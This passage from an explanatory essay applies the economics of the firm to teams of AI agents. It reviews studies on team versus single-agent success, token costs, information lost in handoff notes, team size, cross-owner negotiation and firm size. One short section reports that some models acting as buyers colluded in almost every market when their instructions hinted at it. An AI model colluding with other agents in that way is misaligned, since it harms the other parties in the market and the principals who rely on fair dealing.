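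Comparisons that allow for this are less favourable to teams. In *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026), a team with three roles solved 76.9 per cent of its tasks, and a single agent making the same number of model calls solved 75.4 per cent. Chance could easily produce a gap that small. The two tied under a looser budget that favoured the team.

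Teams can also use far more *tokens*, the short pieces of text that a model processes. In *Single-agent or Multi-agent Systems?* (2025), teams read between 4 and 220 times as many tokens as one AI agent did.

### Tasks that split and tasks that do not

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) ran the largest controlled comparison of AI agent teams with single agents, in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, in 260 combinations of model, task and team design. In the simplest design, several agents worked separately and another joined their answers together without checking them. In the other three, a coordinator assigned and checked the work, the members debated as equals, or the team combined both methods. Each team had the same total budget as the single agent.

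The table gives average success rates for five of the benchmarks.

| Task | One AI agent | Best team design | Worst team design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | About 55% |
| Office work | 62.9% | 66.4% | About 56% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% | About 21% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 51.1% | 44.4% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% | 17.0% |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among AI agents. One can read the news about a merger while another reads the companies' official filings and a third looks at their operations, and a coordinator then combines their findings. Crafting an object in Minecraft is harder to divide because it means looking up a recipe, moving the materials and making the object, in that order. The teams still divided these steps among several members and spent much of their budget on messages. Averaged over all the benchmarks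 and team designs, teams did almost exactly as well as a single agent.

The token budget explains much of the loss. A single AI agent took 7.2 turns on average, while a team that combined a coordinator with discussion among members took 44.3. With about 4,800 tokens for the whole task, the single agent had roughly 670 tokens per turn and the team had roughly 110.

Kim and colleagues fitted a formula to the number of turns, 2.72(*n* + 0.5)^1.724, where *n* is the number of AI agents. It gives about 69 turns for six AI agents and 157 for ten, so the number of turns grows faster than the team. Coase's argument requires organizing costs that rise with a firm's size, and the extra turns are such a cost, one that doesn't depend on lobbying or laziness. But the formula is based on averages for a few team designs that differ in how much their members talk as well as in size. With three AI agents,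 a team that never talked took 11.4 turns and one that debated took 26.1.

Kim and colleagues also conclude that a team rarely helps once a single AI agent succeeds more than about 45 per cent of the time. This held for 15 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark on which they checked it separately, though the office tasks are an exception. The statistical evidence is weaker than this suggests, because all the data come from six benchmarks. Once they allowed for that, the estimated tendency of teams to help less on easier tasks was no longer distinguishable from chance. The threshold is plausible but needs testing on more kinds of task.

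### The cost of passing on what an AI agent has learned

In *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI*, Canhui Liu (2026) proposes the term *contextual transaction cost* for the cost of making what one AI agent knows usable by another. It includes the tokens spent on messages, the details lost in summaries and the work of checking what arrives. Despite the name, when one company runs the whole team, most of this is a cost of organising work inside a firm (Coase's *c*), not a cost of using the market (*m*). Liu finds that teams modelled on human committees and hierarchies often do worse than teams that share one common record, though much of his evidence comes from simulated tasks, whose results depend on the costs he assumed.

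Yibo Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, measured the loss directly using 56 small text games with hidden rules. One game has two dials, two buttons and four lamps, and the player must work out that the lamps show how to set the dials. Each game's rules can be stated in 300 characters. A model given that statement reached the goal 96 per cent of the time, while the same model almost never did without it.

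In one arrangement, a single AI agent played a game eight times and kept its whole history. In another, a chain of eight agents played once each, and each agent left the next a note of at most 300 characters. All six models learned less in the chain. Between 19 and 48 per cent of what a model gained from its own history was lost in the notes, and after eight players the chain had learned as much as a single agent learned in about four games.

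The design resembles Bartlett's experiment with the owl that became a cat, on which Williamson had based his theory of lost control. Yibo Liu could also find out where the loss arose, which is hard to do with people. When each new player received the full record, the loss disappeared, so changing players did not cause it. When players still received only a short note, but the note's writer could read the records of all the earlier games, the chain recovered 70 to 82 per cent of the loss in the games with the largest losses. Most of the loss therefore came from writing summaries of summaries. Telling the writers to list their evidence, or to track what they had confirmed, made little difference.

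A headquarters of AI agents could avoid much of Williamson's problem by reading the original records instead of reports that have passed through several layers. That works only if the records are short enough for one AI agent to read, and a large company's records would be too long.

Handing over unfinished work also takes extra effort. In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) interrupted AI agents partway through programming tasks and had others finish them. In repeated trials on part of the sample, successors that received notes or a record of the earlier work needed 43 to 59 per cent fewer steps than those that received only the files. They did not solve many more tasks, so the missing information affected effort more than success.

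Sometimes the sender has the information but leaves it out. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), where AI systems built other AI agents, a coordinator delegated the programming to an assistant. In 29 of 292 attempts, the result failed because the coordinator had a required detail but did not pass it on. Most of these cases were in compliance work, where the affected attempts averaged 0.18 and the rest 0.44. An AI agent that read the specification and wrote the program itself could not have failed this way.

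Dividing a task among AI agents can also reduce the total amount they read. An AI agent normally rereads its whole history at every step. If each of 20 steps adds one page, it reads 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210 pages. Two AI agents that take ten steps each read 55 pages each, or 110 in total. If the second also needs three pages from the first and rereads them at each of its ten steps, the total is 140. If it needs all ten pages, the total is 210, the same as for one agent.

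*When to Use Subagents* (2026) proves a general version of this result, assuming that someone knows the whole course of the task in advance and divides it correctly. Financial analysis comes close to meeting that condition, but in Minecraft every step needs the result of the one before.

### One large team or ten small ones

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, tested much larger teams on longer work. The 12 tasks included speeding up graphics-chip programs and writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. A program could score every attempt, so the researchers kept the best one. Each AI agent worked for 12 hours. Team members had no manager or assigned roles, but they could read and post notes in a shared forum.

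Teams of ten AI agents beat the best of ten separate agents on eight of 12 tasks. On one of these, classifying the points in a network, a single agent scored 52.1 on average, the best of ten separate agents scored 69.1, and a team of ten scored 79.0. The team's advantage over the ten separate agents must come from what its members shared, not from extra tries, because both groups had ten agents.

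On the four tasks where Wang and colleagues tested a team of 100, it scored lower than a team of 64, and the best of ten teams of ten beat it by 8 to 30 per cent. One reason is that scores vary by chance, and picking the best of ten teams takes advantage of that variation. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of ten attempts is on average about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. On the network task, teams of ten had a mean of 79.0 and a standard deviation of 8.5, so the best of ten teams should score about 79.0 + 1.54 × 8.5 = 92.1. A single team of 100 would have to average 92.1 to do as well.

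The result is clearer evidence of a limit on team size than on firm size. One company can own all ten teams, keep them apart and use the best output, which is selective intervention. Nothing in the experiment prevented this, and it was easy because a program could score the outputs. A company can't choose a product or a chief executive by making ten attempts and keeping the best one.

The experiment also suggests that copies of one system vary more than assumed in the example of ten firms run by copies, where copies with the same information all made the same choice. On the network task, AI agents running the same model differed with a standard deviation of 11.8 points. Random differences between runs therefore protect a company against some shared mistakes, but not against a blind spot the model acquired in training.

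Wang and colleagues found that teams did worse when one member acted as manager and assigned the work. Kim and colleagues had found that a coordinator helped most in financial analysis. The two results may be compatible, because Kim's coordinators also checked the work, while in Wang's experiment a program did the checking, so a manager had less to add.

The cost of tokens may limit team size before quality does. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) measured teams of AI agents that build web applications. Tokens per agent were lowest at around eight agents and then rose. Total token use kept growing with team size, so teams of about eight still cost more than smaller ones.

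A large team of AI agents can work faster than a single agent. In *RoboTeam* (2026), where AI agents direct groups of robot arms, a single agent and three kinds of team each completed 27 to 29 tasks. On tasks that both a team and the single agent completed, the teams were 2.3 to 2.6 times as fast in the median case. With the largest groups of robots, the median task took the single agent 22 hours and a team with a hierarchy 5.5 hours. The teams used more tokens, so whether they are worth using depends on how much a company would pay to finish sooner.

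### What newer models may have changed

Some of these figures are already old because models have improved quickly. Cemri and colleagues collected runs that used models such as GPT-4o, so their failure rates are weak evidence about current systems. Kim and colleagues' most capable models were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. A stronger model will succeed alone on more of their tasks, and by their rule a team will then add less. In *Single-agent or Multi-agent Systems?*, the advantage of several earlier team designs shrank when the researchers replaced the original ChatGPT model with Gemini 2.0 Flash.

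Teams may become useful again as newer models take on harder tasks. Wang and colleagues repeated part of their experiment with a stronger model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and found that teams added little where the task was easy for it but a good deal where the task was still hard. Yibo Liu found a similar pattern with notes, where each model lost most in games at the edge of its ability. With a better model, the loss moved to harder games but did not disappear.

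Kim and colleagues' warning that teams become inefficient beyond three or four members may be out of date for a different reason. They assumed that members share a small fixed budget. In Wang's teams of ten, each member had its own 12 hours, so adding members did not reduce how much thinking each could do.

All of these teams communicate through text. Kim and colleagues suggest that costs could fall if models shared their internal states directly. Patel assumes this kind of sharing in his account of a company run by copies of its chief executive, but none of the experiments described here tested it.

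### AI agents that work for different owners

Most of these experiments have one principal. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) reports on more than 2,500 runs in which each AI agent acted for a different person or organisation and had its own files and instructions. The models included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. In some scenarios the principals wanted the same thing, and in others they were buyers and sellers with opposed interests.

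Even when the AI agents reached a valid contract, 73 times out of 175 they missed a change that would have helped one side without hurting the other. For instance, a supplier might be able to deliver two weeks earlier at a cost of 2, when the buyer would pay 5 for it. If neither raises the matter, they miss a joint gain of 3. The property-rights models assume that bargaining costs nothing and always finds the best arrangement, but these negotiations often did not find it.

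Shekkizhar and colleagues also found no case in which an AI agent checked another's factual claim against a document or database. One agent accepted another's quotations from four websites without opening any of the sites. Checks happened only where the rules of the exchange required them. This is relevant to the argument that AI agents could merge or bind themselves by promises, because both require each side to verify what the other will do, which is harder than checking a quotation.

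Collusion was the closest these runs came to combined goals. When their instructions hinted at collusion, some models playing buyers colluded in almost every market, while others always refused. Without such hints, none colluded. The colluding buyers were still separate AI agents with separate principals.

No study has yet observed AI agents with different owners merging into a single agent that pursues a combined goal. Predictions of such mergers are still based on reasoning about what AI agents could do.

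### Three measures of a firm's size

Data on companies that use AI are harder to interpret than experiments, partly because a company's size can mean its number of employees, its sales, or the range of activities it brings under one owner.

| | Employees | Yearly sales | Activities under one owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | $20 million | Workshop, delivery, shops |
| Hires an outside delivery firm | 75 | $20 million | Workshop, shops |
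| Automates delivery and adds repairs | 75 | $30 million | Workshop, delivery, shops, repairs |

Employment falls by a quarter in both cases, but the company becomes narrower in one and broader in the other, so headcount alone cannot show which way the boundary of the firm has moved. Coase's question is about that boundary, which the last column covers.

Most of the early evidence on AI concerns headcount. *Will AI make companies outsource more, or less?*, an article in the economics newsletter Noahpinion, cites a recent working paper by Kim and Koning, which found that new "AI-native" companies have about 25 per cent fewer employees than their peers. That fits the prediction that AI favours small firms, but it also fits the prediction that AI favours large ones, if those companies do more with fewer people. Founders who build a company around AI may also choose businesses that need few staff,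 so AI may not have caused the whole difference. These companies are also new and may not stay small.

Businesses with no employees show a similar pattern. Noahpinion cites an analysis by the payments company Stripe, which found that these businesses have become more common in the United States since 2008 and that their recent growth was stronger in industries that use more AI. Changes in health insurance and tax rules also encouraged them.

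The newsletter's author, for example, employs nobody and relies on Substack to publish and sell his work, X to advertise it and Stripe to collect payment. His business is tiny by all three measures, but it adds to the sales of much larger companies. An economy can therefore gain many small firms while a few of their suppliers grow very large, much as Klein and Wieczorek predict.

Noahpinion's evidence on the range of firms' activities comes from an older technology, broadband internet. Bergeaud and colleagues (2023) studied French firms in the 2000s, when broadband reached different places at different times. Firms that got a connection spent more on outside services and employed people in fewer kinds of occupation. Coase's theory implies this narrowing if the internet lowered the cost of using the market by more than the cost of organising work inside the firm.

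AI can help a buyer find suppliers and check their reputations, but fraudsters can also use it to invent a supplier, with a website and fake satisfied customers. Noahpinion cites a BBC report on foreign sellers who used AI-generated images and life stories to pose as family businesses in Britain. If buyers need expensive AI systems to detect such frauds, using the market could cost more, and companies would have a reason to do more of the work themselves.

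Brynjolfsson and Hitzig link computers to the growth of the large American retail chains. This growth suggests that computers lead to larger firms, mainly as measured by sales, though Walmart's workforce also grew. Information technology was therefore associated with more employees at large retailers and fewer kinds of employee at French firms. These findings are compatible because a retailer can open thousands of shops without adding new kinds of work, and a French firm that hires an outside accountant can still increase its sales.
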